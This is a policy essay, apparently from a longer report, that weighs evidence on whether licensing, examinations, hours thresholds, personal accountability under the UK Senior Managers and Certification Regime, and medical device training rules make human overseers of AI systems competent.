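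Customers paid little attention to licences. A professional's chance of winning a job did not change noticeably when the website added a badge confirming their licence, but it jumped after their first review. In a separate survey of people who had recently bought home services, fewer than 1% put licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone.

Farronato and colleagues warn that customers can't observe every defect, and that their data may miss rare but costly mistakes. An electrician can leave dangerous wiring inside a wall and still get a five-star rating. Ratings would be an even worse guide to the competence of AI overseers. A claimant who wrongly loses housing support usually doesn't know that a reviewer overlooked a payslip, and can't choose a different reviewer next time.

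Most other research on licensing is similarly discouraging. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020), an American policy research centre, cites a Mercatus Center review of 19 studies. Three found that licensing improved outcomes for consumers, four found that it worsened them, and 12 were unclear, mixed or neutral. This count gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones.

### Midwives and the weakest teachers

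The clearest benefit of licensing comes from midwifery, which had hardly any standards beforehand. In the early twentieth century, many American women gave birth at home with midwives, many of whom had little formal training. States and cities began to require licences at different times. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, used these differences between 1900 and 1940 to estimate the effect. Requiring a licence reduced maternal mortality by 7 to 8%, which would mean 42 to 48 fewer deaths per 100,000 births if 600 mothers would otherwise have died. It may also have modestly reduced infant mortality.

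Death is a much better outcome to study than patient satisfaction, because it doesn't depend on what the patient noticed. The laws could also make midwives learn something useful, because doctors knew by 1900 that dirty hands and instruments could cause fatal infections after childbirth.

Licensing midwives has not always had this effect. Between 1989 and 2021, some American states began to license midwives who were not nurses. Kiser (2024) found that home births rose by 20 to 30%, with little evidence of change in the health of mothers or babies. These laws widened women's choice of provider instead of restricting it, and they mattered most for low-risk pregnancies, so they are a poor test of whether stricter standards save lives.

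Thresholds may also raise quality more among the weakest practitioners than among average ones. Larsen, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution*, combined survey data on 26,280 American teachers with data on 37 kinds of state requirement from 1991 to 2007. They reduced the requirements to an index of strictness, which depended mostly on academic courses in subjects such as mathematics and English. When a state's index rose by one standard deviation, quality at the 10th percentile of secondary school teachers rose by 0.14 standard deviations. They found no significant change in average quality or at the 90th percentile, and no effect on primary school teachers.

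This is a small gain, enough to move a teacher from the 10th percentile to about the 13th if quality follows a bell curve. Larsen and colleagues also measured quality by the selectivity of the colleges teachers had attended, so they can say who entered teaching but not whether those people taught better. Testing requirements had no robust effect in their data, which is consistent with Angrist and Guryan's findings.

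Raising the minimum level of competence is still worthwhile in AI oversight, because a few bad reviewers can account for many of the missed errors. Suppose ten reviewers each see 50 wrong recommendations. Nine of them catch 40, as Reviewer A did, and the tenth catches 5, like Reviewer B. The tenth reviewer accounts for 45 of the 135 missed errors, or a third.

### What doctors' scores predict

Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, examined how the outcomes of new doctors' hospital patients related to the doctors' scores on the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certification examination and to their ratings during residency, their hospital training. The study covered nearly 7,000 newly trained hospital doctors and half a million hospital stays, according to ABIM's *Certification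 Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024). Higher examination scores were associated with fewer deaths and readmissions, but higher ratings at the end of residency were not.

ABIM has an obvious interest in that result. ACGME (2025), which runs the residency ratings, publicised a different one, that doctors rated higher for professionalism and communication later gave their patients a better experience. Both results could easily be right, because a knowledge examination has more to do with diagnosis and a communication rating has more to do with what patients notice. A manager's appraisal of an AI reviewer might likewise predict whether claimants find the reviewer polite but not how many errors the reviewer catches.

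Examination scores can predict good work even if requiring the examination improves no one's work, because able doctors may do well at both. Similarly, Cowan and Goldhaber (2018) note that performance assessments often predict how effective a teacher is, but that there is relatively little evidence on how requiring them changes the teaching workforce.

Comparing certified doctors with uncertified ones gives less consistent results than comparing doctors by examination score. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* reviews several older studies. In one, Chen and colleagues examined the records of 101,251 heart attack patients and found that certified doctors more often met standards of good care, but their patients were no less likely to die. Norcini and colleagues, also studying heart attacks, found lower mortality among certified doctors' patients. A certificate reduces a score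 to pass or fail, which discards much of the information an employer could use.

There is also a limit to what testing individuals can achieve. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, a study of American medical licensing examination scores, attributed 5% of the variability in patients' likelihood of dying to doctors and 12% to hospitals. If AI oversight is similar, reviewers' caseloads, screens and managers may matter more than their certificates.

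### One examination with two sets of contents

Most of these studies compare stricter requirements with looser ones, so they are little help in deciding what an examination should contain. The American qualification examination for investment advisers is more informative because its contents changed while the requirement to pass it remained. According to MIT Sloan, an association of state securities regulators designs the examination, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry body, administers it. In 2010 the examination's coverage shifted from rules and ethics towards technical material.

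Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the version with more rules and ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct than those who had passed the technical version. According to Insurance Journal's *Can Ethics Be Taught?* (2019), this was the first large-sample study of how rules and ethics training affects behaviour in the financial sector.

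People who passed before and after the change might differ in other ways. But Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that neither selection nor knowledge of specific rules fully explains the gap, and that the examination seems to have affected what advisers regarded as acceptable. Sutherland suggests that ethics training makes people value their reputation more and makes misconduct psychologically harder to commit.

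This study is the best evidence here that preparing for an examination can change how people behave at work, apart from the examination's effect on who gets in. It also suggests that training may improve the "fitting intentions" that Sterz and colleagues require of overseers. A caseworker who has learned that approving an unread file is a serious wrong may be more likely to open the payslips. But the study does not show that an examination would help the caseworker notice a wrong figure, which takes perceptiveness rather than honesty.

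The result also does not mean that every examination needs more ethics. People will spend only limited time preparing, so every topic displaces another. If a law requires overseers to pass "an accredited examination", whoever writes the questions makes the most important decision, which is what to test. They could replace case exercises with questions about the wording of the AI Act, and every overseer's certificate would still be valid.

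### The 1,500-hour rule

Thresholds based on hours measure how long someone has practised, not how well they perform. The best-known example is in aviation. After a regional airliner operated by Colgan crashed in bad weather near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, the victims' families campaigned for stricter requirements. In 2010 Congress passed a law that, from August 2013, required first officers, who fly beside the captain, to hold an airline transport pilot certificate. The certificate normally requires 1,500 hours of flying. Regional airlines had commonly hired pilots with as few as 250 hours, according to ALPA (2026), the pilots' union, which strongly supports the rule.

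Supporters of requiring 1,500 flight hours for first officers credit the rule with the improved safety record of US airlines. According to Flying's *Flight Safety Foundation Calls for Sweeping Changes to Pilot Training*, nobody has backed this claim with solid data, and only a handful of other countries have the same requirement. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes a report, based on cockpit observations of pilots' performance, that found "little or no scientific evidence" for the industry's customary thresholds, including the 1,500 hours.

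In 50 major American airline accidents between 1991 and 2010, 48 of the first officers had at least 2,000 flight hours, so the rule would not have kept them out of the cockpit. But without knowing how many first officers had fewer hours at the time, we can't tell whether inexperienced pilots were more dangerous.

Results from airline training also raise doubts about the rule. Among pilots hired since it took effect, those with 1,500 hours or fewer needed less extra training than those with more. But the rule admits pilots with fewer hours only if they have certain military or academic backgrounds, so their schooling may explain the difference. If it does, the results still suggest that the kind of training matters more than the number of hours.

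AirlineGeeks' *The 1,500-Hour Rule Explained* (2025) reports that many aspiring pilots now build up hours by teaching beginners or towing banners. Such work probably gives them little practice at flying an airliner through ice with a colleague. Europe has a multi-crew licence based on assessed proficiency, and its supporters believe it could produce equally good pilots in fewer hours.

In 2022 the American airline Republic asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let graduates of its academy qualify after 750 hours instead of 1,500, as military pilots can. The FAA refused because Republic "has not presented sufficient evidence or data" that its training was equivalent. The demand was reasonable, but nobody had to provide such evidence for the 1,500-hour requirement. Once a number is in the law, anyone who wants to change it bears the burden of proof.

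The rule may still have helped indirectly. The Air Current, a trade publication, suggests that it gave pilots more power to push back, presumably because airlines could no longer replace them as easily. Overseers who are hard to replace might also find it easier to refuse an unreasonable caseload.

Hours of experience are probably an even worse measure of competence for AI reviewers than for pilots. A student pilot who lands badly knows at once, but a caseworker who approves a wrong recommendation may never find out. Reviewer B could therefore spend 1,500 hours approving nearly everything without improving. Minimum reading volumes for radiologists also assume that practice builds competence, whereas American nuclear operators must work regular shifts and pass a test every year.

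### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things.

| Requirement | Alternative | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwife licences (Anderson and colleagues) | No licence, often little training | Mothers' deaths | 7 to 8% fewer |
| Stricter dental licensing (Kleiner and Kudrle) | More lenient licensing | Recruits' dental health | No effect found |
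| Tests for teachers (Angrist and Guryan) | Other state requirements, but no compulsory test | Selectivity of teachers' colleges | No clear effect |
| More academic courses for teachers (Larsen and colleagues) | Fewer such courses | Selectivity of teachers' colleges | Small gain among the weakest |
| Stricter licensing of home services (Farronato and colleagues) | More lenient or no licensing | Ratings and repeat use | No effect found |
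| More ethics in an examination (Kowaleski and colleagues) | Same examination with less ethics | Misconduct | One-fourth less likely |

The effect of a requirement seems to depend heavily on how much training practitioners already have. A first licence for untrained midwives can remove dangerous ignorance, whereas a harder examination for dentists with years of schooling may only exclude people who would have been good enough. The outcome being measured also matters. Anderson et al. and Kowaleski et al. both measured a harm that the requirement was supposed to prevent, and both found a benefit. The studies of teachers and home services used indirect measures of quality, which could miss a real improvement. However, dental health is a direct measure, and strict licensing did not improve it.

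Many people who oversee AI, like many early midwives, have had no training for the job, so a first requirement could achieve more than studies of established professions suggest. But the midwifery laws could draw on knowledge that already saved lives, and nobody yet has an equally reliable way to teach people to catch AI errors. A compulsory course that taught nothing useful would cost money and deter people without improving oversight.

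Overseers also start with different levels of training. A radiologist who checks AI readings has already passed demanding examinations, so requiring another general licence would be more like tightening dental licensing. A short test on the particular system's errors could still help, because the radiologist's qualifications may not cover them. An agency worker who reviews benefit claims after a morning's induction is more like the untrained midwife, and has more to gain from even a basic requirement.

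A government could find out whether a requirement works by introducing it in stages. If half of its welfare offices began testing reviewers in January and the other half a year later, independent experts could recheck a random sample of decisions from both groups. They would need to count wrong overrides as well as missed errors, and record how many good reviewers quit. Choosing the early offices by lottery would make the comparison more reliable than most licensing research and cost little beyond the rechecking.

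## Whether personal accountability produces competence: the UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime

An employer free to choose its own overseers may choose cheap ones. A legislator who doesn't want to require a diploma or a test can make a named manager answer personally for failures, in the hope that the manager will take care to appoint capable people. British finance has worked this way since 2016, under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR).

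The regime is a response to the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making", according to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. The regime covered banks first, then insurers from December 2018 and most other firms regulated by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) from December 2019.

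### From appointment to blame

Suppose a bank uses an AI system that recommends whether to approve loans. Forty reviewers check the recommendations, and the bank needs a new head of operations, who will be in charge of its technology. The regime then works as follows:

1. The bank judges whether its candidate for head of operations is "fit and proper". The test covers honesty, integrity and reputation, competence and capability, and financial soundness. The bank then asks the PRA, the FCA or both to approve the candidate, who normally can't start without approval.
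2. The bank writes a statement of responsibilities, which lists what the new manager will answer for. A separate map shows how all the senior managers' duties fit together, so that nobody can later say the loan system belonged to someone else.
3. The bank itself vets more junior staff whose jobs could cause significant harm to the firm or its customers, which may include the loan reviewers. It must assess them when it appoints them and again every year, and give those who pass a certificate, as HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains. It must also get references from their employers over the previous six years.
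4. Nearly all staff must follow conduct rules, which require integrity, skill, care and openness with regulators. The bank must train them in these rules and report any disciplinary action it takes over a breach.
5. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to control their part of the business. If the loan system wrongly rejects thousands of applicants, the regulators will ask what the head of operations did to prevent it. They may take account of the bank's size and complexity, and of how well she arranged and monitored the work she delegated.

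Banks must also be able to withhold or reclaim part of a senior manager's bonus. The head of operations could therefore lose part of hers over the loan system even if no regulator opened a case against her.

### A broad standard inside a fixed procedure

The SM&CR combines both approaches. The law specifies who must assess whom and how often, but its standard, "competence and capability", is about as vague as the EU's "necessary competence". A bank must assess each certified reviewer every year but doesn't have to find out whether the reviewer can spot a wrong recommendation.

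The FCA's Training and Competence rules add specified thresholds for some jobs. Retail investment advisers, who recommend investments to members of the public, must hold a specified qualification, and their employers must also judge them fit and proper.

| Requirement | What the law or regulator fixes | What the firm decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of senior managers | Which jobs need approval | Whom to put forward |
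| Annual certification | How often the firm assesses people | How to assess them and what counts as competent |
| Adviser qualifications | What an adviser must have passed | Whether a qualified adviser is good enough to employ |
| Reasonable steps | That a named manager must take them | Which steps to take, though a regulator may later disagree |

Combining a qualification with an employer's assessment makes sense for advisers because the qualification can exclude people who lack basic knowledge, and the employer can exclude those who passed but do the job badly. A similar combination could deal with Reviewer B, who has a law degree but misses most errors, if the employer's assessment measured how many errors B caught.

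A qualification is also easier to design for advisers than for AI reviewers. Advisers at every firm need much of the same knowledge about tax or pensions, so they can all take the same exam. But the skill needed to check a loan system may depend on the particular system.

The FCA advises firms to build certification into their existing personnel and performance processes, and suggests that panels including senior managers can consider marginal cases. This helps a bank decide who should assess a loan reviewer whose competence is in doubt, but without the reviewer's error rates, the panel would have little evidence on which to judge.

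### Why a named manager might choose better or worse

The main argument for personal accountability is that it makes ignorance risky for managers. A head of operations who has never asked how many errors her reviewers miss would struggle to show that she took reasonable steps. She can also act on the answer by moving weak reviewers to other work or cutting the caseload. A rule that only set standards for the reviewers would put no such pressure on her.

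But she has to defend her steps, which may not be the same as getting good results. She could send all 40 reviewers on a course and file the attendance list. Or she could test them on past loans with known errors and find that six of them catch almost none. She would learn far more from the test, but it would also create a record that she knew about the problem. If she then failed to fix it, she might be in more trouble than a manager who had only bought the course.

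Personal accountability could lead firms to require the credentials that a broad duty was meant to avoid. A nervous manager may require every reviewer to hold a diploma, because one is easy to show to an investigator. Half of firms responding to a 2020 PRA survey reported that the regime had increased risk aversion, and some attributed this partly to unclear expectations about documentation.

The regulators could influence this choice by saying what evidence they find persuasive. If they treated reviewers' results on cases with known errors as better evidence of reasonable steps than attendance lists, managers would have a selfish reason to test their reviewers. The regulators would also need to reassure managers that finding and dealing with a weak reviewer's problems counts in their favour.

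### What banks told their regulator

For its 2020 evaluation, the PRA surveyed 140 banks and insurers, of which 120 replied.

| Effect of the regime | Share of respondents reporting it |
|---|---|
| Better behaviour in the industry (senior managers' answers) | 94% |
| Better working practices among themselves and close colleagues (senior managers' answers) | 83% |
| Certification mostly or always promotes better conduct | 86% |
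| Better handovers between staff | 94% |
| Better compliance and ethics training | 85% |
| Better recruitment | 52% |

The recruitment figure is the most relevant to whether accountable managers appoint more capable people, and it is much lower than the others. Most firms also said the regime's vetting tools had supported higher professional standards. But these are opinions about standards, and the PRA did not measure whether anyone had become better at their job.

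The high figure for handovers is useful in itself. A new head of operations who inherits a loan system needs to know which faults her predecessor found, and a written list of responsibilities makes it harder to leave the system out of the handover.

Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, an article for a professional body in the securities industry, asks whether the PRA's optimism is premature and points out that the sample covered less than 10% of some 1,500 institutions. Candour is probably a bigger problem than sample size, since 120 replies are enough to estimate a percentage reasonably well if the firms are representative and candid. A bank has good reason to tell its supervisor that the supervisor's rules are working, and the PRA itself urges caution for this reason. Reid's own interviewees would talk about compliance with the regime only anonymously.

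A Banking Standards Board survey provides stronger evidence because it asked bank employees rather than the managers in charge of compliance. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This modest improvement may have had causes other than the regime, such as public anger at bankers or a change in the mix of firms surveyed.

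Taking responsibility is also different from being competent. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, describes the regime's aim as improving banking culture by making individuals responsible and clarifying how they should behave. The regime could achieve this without making reviewers any better at noticing a wrong income figure.

### Few refusals and few investigations

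In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications to approve senior managers. It approved 1,146, and firms withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected anyone, but firms can withdraw candidates who seem likely to fail, so approval may not be automatic. The figures don't show how many withdrawals were related to competence. The regulators interviewed only about 5% of candidates.

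The regulators had also made little use of time-limited and conditional approvals, which seem well suited to gaps in skill. The parliamentary commission had wanted regulators to have both options for cases such as when a candidate still had to acquire a particular skill. In the regime's first four and a half years, the PRA gave only 24 time-limited approvals and no conditional ones. One deterrent was that such an approval normally led to a published decision notice, which a candidate might find embarrassing.

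Formal investigations were rare too. The PRA opened 26 into individuals between January 2016 and its evaluation in December 2020, when it supervised about 7,850 senior management roles. That is roughly one investigation a year for every 1,500 roles. The risk per person was somewhat higher, because some people hold several roles and the FCA can bring its own cases. The cases that had led to action by 2020 mostly concerned breaches of older standards, so they are weak evidence of how the PRA enforces the new ones.

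Firms also reported few breaches. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notifications of disciplinary action against senior managers under the conduct rules and 104 concerning certified staff, numbers it called modest. Firms cut bonuses over nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA's pay rules already required this, and the PRA could not confirm that the SM&CR had added to the practice.

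Low numbers could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that firms and regulators overlook it. Either way, a head of operations is unlikely to fear an investigation in any given year. Much of the pressure on her probably comes from routine supervision, and the PRA describes its side of the regime as led by supervision rather than enforcement. PRA supervisors increasingly ask banks to name the senior manager responsible for fixing a given problem, and about 70% of the supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

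The regime's effects may not transfer well to other users of AI. A large bank meets its supervisors regularly, so a manager who promises to test the loan reviewers can expect the supervisors to ask about it later. A recruitment agency with six staff has no such supervisor. If the law made its owner personally responsible for AI oversight, the owner might hear nothing more about it until an applicant sued.

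### When a certificate becomes a formality

In 2025 the government consulted on removing the certification requirement from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Most of the 58 responses supported this. Firms with many certified staff described thousands of assessments a year that took up the time of managers, personnel departments and compliance teams. Several said the certificate itself had become a formality that added little to what they already recorded.

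A small minority disagreed, arguing that certification reinforces individual accountability below the senior managers. Some feared that without a statutory duty, standards would become inconsistent, particularly in smaller firms. Others worried that firms would cut back oversight of staff who deal with customers.

Many of the respondents had a financial interest in lighter rules. Of the 54 organisations HM Treasury lists, most are financial firms or their trade associations, and only one, the Financial Services Consumer Panel, clearly represents consumers. Firms can say what certification costs them, but they are less likely to notice when it protects a customer from a bad adviser. Professional bodies that sell training have a financial interest in stricter rules.

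In the 2020 survey, by contrast, 86% of firms told the PRA that certification mostly or always promoted better conduct. The two groups of respondents were different, and a firm can value vetting while disliking an annual statutory deadline. Even so, firms gave the favourable answers to their supervisor and criticised the requirement when the government offered to remove it. Neither set of answers is a good substitute for measuring what certified staff do.

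If the certificate has become a formality, the reason may be that the law requires firms to issue one every year but doesn't specify what the assessment must include. Suppose each annual assessment takes two hours. In that time, a loan reviewer could check 20 past applications at six minutes each. If 10 of them contained a known error, someone as good as Reviewer A would catch about 8, and someone like Reviewer B about 1. The firm would use the same amount of the reviewer's time and learn how well the reviewer catches errors, though it would have to pay someone to prepare the cases.

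The government has decided to go ahead, but much of the reform needs an act of Parliament.

| Change | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Adjustments within the regulators' existing powers | The FCA and PRA published final rules on 22 April |
| Reducing the number of senior management roles | The regulators can already do this |
| Removing certification, including the annual renewal, from the Act | Needs legislation, after which the regulators may write replacement rules |
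| Letting firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators, without prior approval | Needs legislation |
| Removing the statutory duties to train staff in the conduct rules and report breaches | Needs legislation |
| Letting firms apply for time-limited or conditional approval without a formal notice | Needs legislation |

The government said it would introduce the legislation as soon as parliamentary time allowed. It also promised to time the removal of certification so that there is no gap before any replacement rules take effect. Firms must keep certifying their staff until the law changes.

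The reform would let the regulators decide how precise their rules should be. They might replace certification with a broad duty to employ suitable people, which would produce the inconsistent standards the minority feared. Or they might drop the annual assessment for low-risk jobs and require a proper test for the few where a mistake does the most harm. Respondents asked for rules that concentrated on high-risk roles. The regulators and the government share a target of halving the regime's burden, which will make it harder to add any new test.

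Easier conditional approvals could be useful for AI. The regulators could approve a head of operations who knows banking well but has never run an AI system, on condition that within six months she learns how the loan system fails. Notification would make this harder, because the regulators would see the candidate only after the firm had assessed her. A minority of respondents warned that firms might then appoint unsuitable people under internal pressure, for example from a group's headquarters.

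### Which manager answers for AI

The regime has no senior management role specifically for AI. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA and PRA told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that it doesn't need one. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention at many firms to fall on the chief operations role, because the person who holds it normally runs the technology.

That job was already difficult to fill. In the PRA's 2020 survey, a few firms said they had trouble recruiting for it because its responsibilities were so broad, and some people consulted for the evaluation found it hard to attract candidates from technology companies. Adding responsibility for AI makes the job broader still. A head of operations may know how to keep a loan system running but not whether its recommendations are any good, which is for the head of lending to judge.

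A dedicated AI manager could have the right expertise but might also give everyone else an excuse to stop paying attention. The head of lending could blame the AI manager for bad loans, much as bankers once avoided blame by pointing to collective decisions. It may be better to divide the responsibility explicitly, so that the head of operations answers for keeping the system running and the head of lending answers for whether reviewers catch its mistakes.

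The regulators could ask for this without creating a new role. The PRA has told firms to make one or more senior managers responsible for particular new risks, such as crypto assets and climate change. In the 2020 survey, 72% of firms found such requirements and guidance helpful in clarifying responsibilities.

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators were "not doing enough" about AI and were exposing consumers to potentially serious harm, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The committee wanted the FCA's guidance to cover existing consumer protection rules and the level of accountability and assurance expected under the SM&CR. The request for assurance matters for competence because a manager can give assurance only with some evidence that her reviewers and systems work.

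The FCA's October examples of good and poor practice were its main answer. LawFuel reports that they cover governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the treatment of customers, including vulnerable ones. Drawing on a press release, Wraight (2026) says in *Data Quality for AI Governance* that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, with governance lagging behind the use of AI.

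Unclear accountability is an awkward finding for the SM&CR because the regime's main purpose is to make clear who answers for what, and banks had worked under it for ten years by then. The finding shows that a firm can have a complete set of statements of responsibilities and still not know who answers for its AI. It doesn't prove that accountability fails to improve oversight, because firms might have been even more careless without it.

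The FCA could collect better evidence through its existing AI Live Testing programme, which lets firms try AI systems in real-world conditions with regulatory support, according to FOW. If a firm tested the reviewers alongside the system, the FCA could learn and publish how many errors they catch, instead of relying on what firms say about their own governance.

### When no employee makes the decision

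The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA, sets out five levels of AI autonomy. According to Freshfields (2026), its central insight is that finance is moving from assistance to delegation, in which AI acts continuously for people who used to make occasional decisions themselves. Tamara Raoufi, a lawyer quoted in TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, says this makes it harder to determine who is responsible, and more important to get the answer right.

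Delegating decisions to AI also weakens the parts of the regime that deal most directly with competence, because certificates and adviser qualifications apply to people. An adviser who checks investment advice drafted by an AI system still needs a qualification and an annual assessment. But if an AI agent moves a customer's savings between accounts every night, no adviser approves each transfer, so the bank has nobody to assess for that task. As people make fewer of the decisions, the regime depends more on the senior manager and on whoever supervises the system.

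The reasonable steps standard can still apply, but the steps have to change. Suppose the agent makes 100,000 transfers a night and gets 0.1% of them wrong. Nobody can check them all, but staff could check a random 1,000 and would expect to find about one error. If the error rate rose to 1%, they would expect to find about ten. A manager who ordered these checks, and made sure someone could stop the agent, would have a much better defence than one who relied on a certificate from the supplier. The staff would need to know some statistics and have the confidence to halt a profitable service, and the adviser qualification was not designed to test either.

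The Mills Review recommends a "disciplined and progressive" adaptation of the existing rules. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the Senior Managers Regime will stay as it is, though the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI. The FCA will also review the boundary of what it regulates.

That boundary matters because banks often depend on companies outside it. The FCA addressed its November expectations for AI agents to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. But the SM&CR applies to people at regulated firms, so a software company outside the boundary has no senior manager who answers to the FCA for how well its staff oversee an agent it supplies to a bank. The bank's head of operations still answers for the bank's use of the agent. She can ask the supplier for error rates and warning of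 any changes, but a supplier that serves hundreds of banks may not feel obliged to reply.

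## Whether training rules for medical device users work

Medical device law divides legal responsibility for users' competence between the company that makes a device and the organisation whose staff use it. The SM&CR, by contrast, does not cover a bank's outside software suppliers. In breast screening, regulators have also set how many mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) a person must read, and researchers have compared those numbers with how well people read the images.

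### The manufacturer, the hospital and the nurse

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse sets. Under Annex I of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer must first try to make the pump safe by design, then add protections such as alarms, and then give users safety information and, "where appropriate", training. The manufacturer must consider users' technical knowledge, experience, education and training, and where they will use the pump. If nurses need special training to use it, the manufacturer must say so in the instructions.

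The Regulation sets no qualification for the nurse, but it does for one of the manufacturer's staff, the person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person's duties include checking that the company keeps its technical documents up to date. As adopted in 2017, Article 15 requires them to have a degree in a relevant field, such as law, medicine or engineering, and a year's experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices. Four years of that experience can replace the degree.

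Kaplow's reasoning about when it is worth specifying requirements would predict this difference. The compliance job is much the same at every manufacturer, so one description fits, whereas device users range from surgeons to patients who treat themselves at home. But the Regulation is therefore more precise about someone who works on documents than about the person who could give a patient ten times the right dose.

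National law fills part of the gap. In Germany, an ordinance on operating medical devices, the MPBetreibV, requires staff to be instructed in the use of, in principle, every device (Müller, Jacob and colleagues, 2021). According to guidance from APS (2021), a German patient safety coalition, someone authorised by the manufacturer instructs the hospital's designated staff, who can then instruct their colleagues. The hospital must organise the process, name the people in charge, pay for it and choose a system for recording each instruction. Germany has since reissued the ordinance, but a doctors' association's summary of the new version, KVN's *Übersicht der neuen Medizinprodukte-Betreiberverordnung* (2025), still lists instruction and device logs among the subjects it covers.

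APS sets the demanding goal that every user be able to use the device safely after instruction, and warns that instruction does not replace training on the device. A hospital can easily prove that a nurse attended a pump demonstration, but it is much harder to prove that she could correct a wrong dose on a night shift eight months later. An inspector can't assess that ability from the attendance log alone.

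### Why the FDA puts training last

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, regards training as a weaker safeguard than safer design. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) ranks safeguards in an order taken from a risk management standard. The right-hand column applies this ranking to the welfare office.

| Order of preference | FDA's example | Possible equivalent for AI that reads benefit claims |
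|---|---|---|
| 1. Safer design | A connector that cannot fit the wrong part | A screen that puts the income the AI used beside the income on the payslip |
| 2. Protective measures | A low-battery alert | An alert when the two figures differ |
| 3. Information and training | A warning in the manual, or training to avoid the error | A lesson on comparing the figures |

Training ranks last because it depends on memory, and the FDA warns that knowledge from training "can decay over time". Written warnings have a similar weakness, since the user may not have the manual at hand. A connector that fits only the right part works equally well whether the nurse using it is new or tired.

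If most of the errors caseworkers miss concern income, an alert might prevent more harm than a 20-hour course. A law that regulated only the caseworkers' competence would give the developer no reason to build that alert.

The ranking is harder to apply when the machine makes the judgement. One of the FDA's examples of safer design is automating a task that people often get wrong by hand. That removes their mistakes, but someone then has to catch the automated system's mistakes. Designers can build an alert for a wrong income figure because they know what that error looks like. But overseers are there partly to catch errors that nobody anticipated, and catching those depends more on training and judgement.

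The FDA also expects evidence about the training itself. It recommends that manufacturers finish development with a test in which typical users carry out every critical task, meaning one that could cause serious harm if users did it wrongly or not at all. Participants use the final design in realistic conditions, and the manufacturer's employees normally can't take part. Participants should receive about the same training as real users would, which means none if most real users would get little or none. If they still make errors on critical tasks, a manufacturer that proposes "additional training" has to provide data showing that it would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

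These are recommendations, and manufacturers may propose another approach, but they are stricter about training than anything in Article 14 or Article 26 of the AI Act. Under those articles, a provider of benefits software can tell the welfare office to train its caseworkers without checking that the training helps.

The FDA generally wants at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If a proportion p of all users would make a particular error, the chance that at least one of 15 participants makes it is

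1 − (1 − p)^15

| Share of users who would make the error | Chance that the test reveals it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

A small test is therefore likely to catch common mistakes, such as overlooking the payslips, but likely to miss a mistake that only one caseworker in a hundred makes, such as misunderstanding the override button.

The FDA also wants manufacturers to consider testing rare situations in which a mistake would be dangerous. Manufacturers can stage these situations rather than wait for them to happen, but test participants expect something to go wrong, unlike someone who has watched a system run smoothly for nine months.

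The timing of a test also matters, because people perform best straight after a lesson. To find out how fast the skill fades, a manufacturer could test different users after a week, three months and a year. Without those results, a legislator who requires an annual refresher is in effect guessing how long the skill lasts. If most people forget how to halt the system within three months, an annual refresher would leave them unprepared for most of the year.

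### A tenfold difference in required reading

American rules for mammography set the amount of practice a doctor needs rather than leaving it to the hospital. eCFR's *Quality standards* lists the requirements for interpreting mammograms alone: a medical licence, either specialist certification or three months of formal training, 60 hours of education in mammography, and 240 examinations read under supervision, normally in the preceding six months. To stay qualified, the doctor must interpret at least 960 examinations every 24 months and earn 15 education credits every 36 months. A doctor who reads too few must make up the shortfall under supervision, up to 240 examinations, before working alone again.

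When the FDA proposed these rules, it acknowledged in the Federal Register (1996) that there was no national standard and no continuing competency test for interpreting mammograms. Hours and reading volumes were therefore substitutes for a measure of competence.

England expects readers to read more than ten times the American minimum, which works out at 480 mammograms a year. Official *Arbitration guidance* from 2016 describes a qualified reader as someone who reads more than 5,000 a year, including 4,000 from screening and 1,500 as the first of the two people who check each case. Australia requires 2,000. According to *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021), the English figure originally came from expert opinion, not from evidence that it would affect performance. Nobody seems to have set these numbers by measuring the point at which readers become competent.

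*Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* then tested the idea on 759 readers in England, who examined the mammograms of 6.1 million women between 2014 and 2017. The table shows its estimates for readers with different workloads. The last column is the number of women recalled for further tests minus the number of cancers found.

| Mammograms read per year | Women recalled per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 | Women recalled unnecessarily per 1,000 |
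|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 58 | 7.6 | about 50 |
| 5,000 | 53 | 7.6 | about 45 |
| 10,000 | 45 | 7.7 | about 37 |

Busier readers found about as many cancers as less busy readers and caused fewer false alarms. So they seem to be better at telling cancer from harmless tissue, not just more reluctant to recall women.

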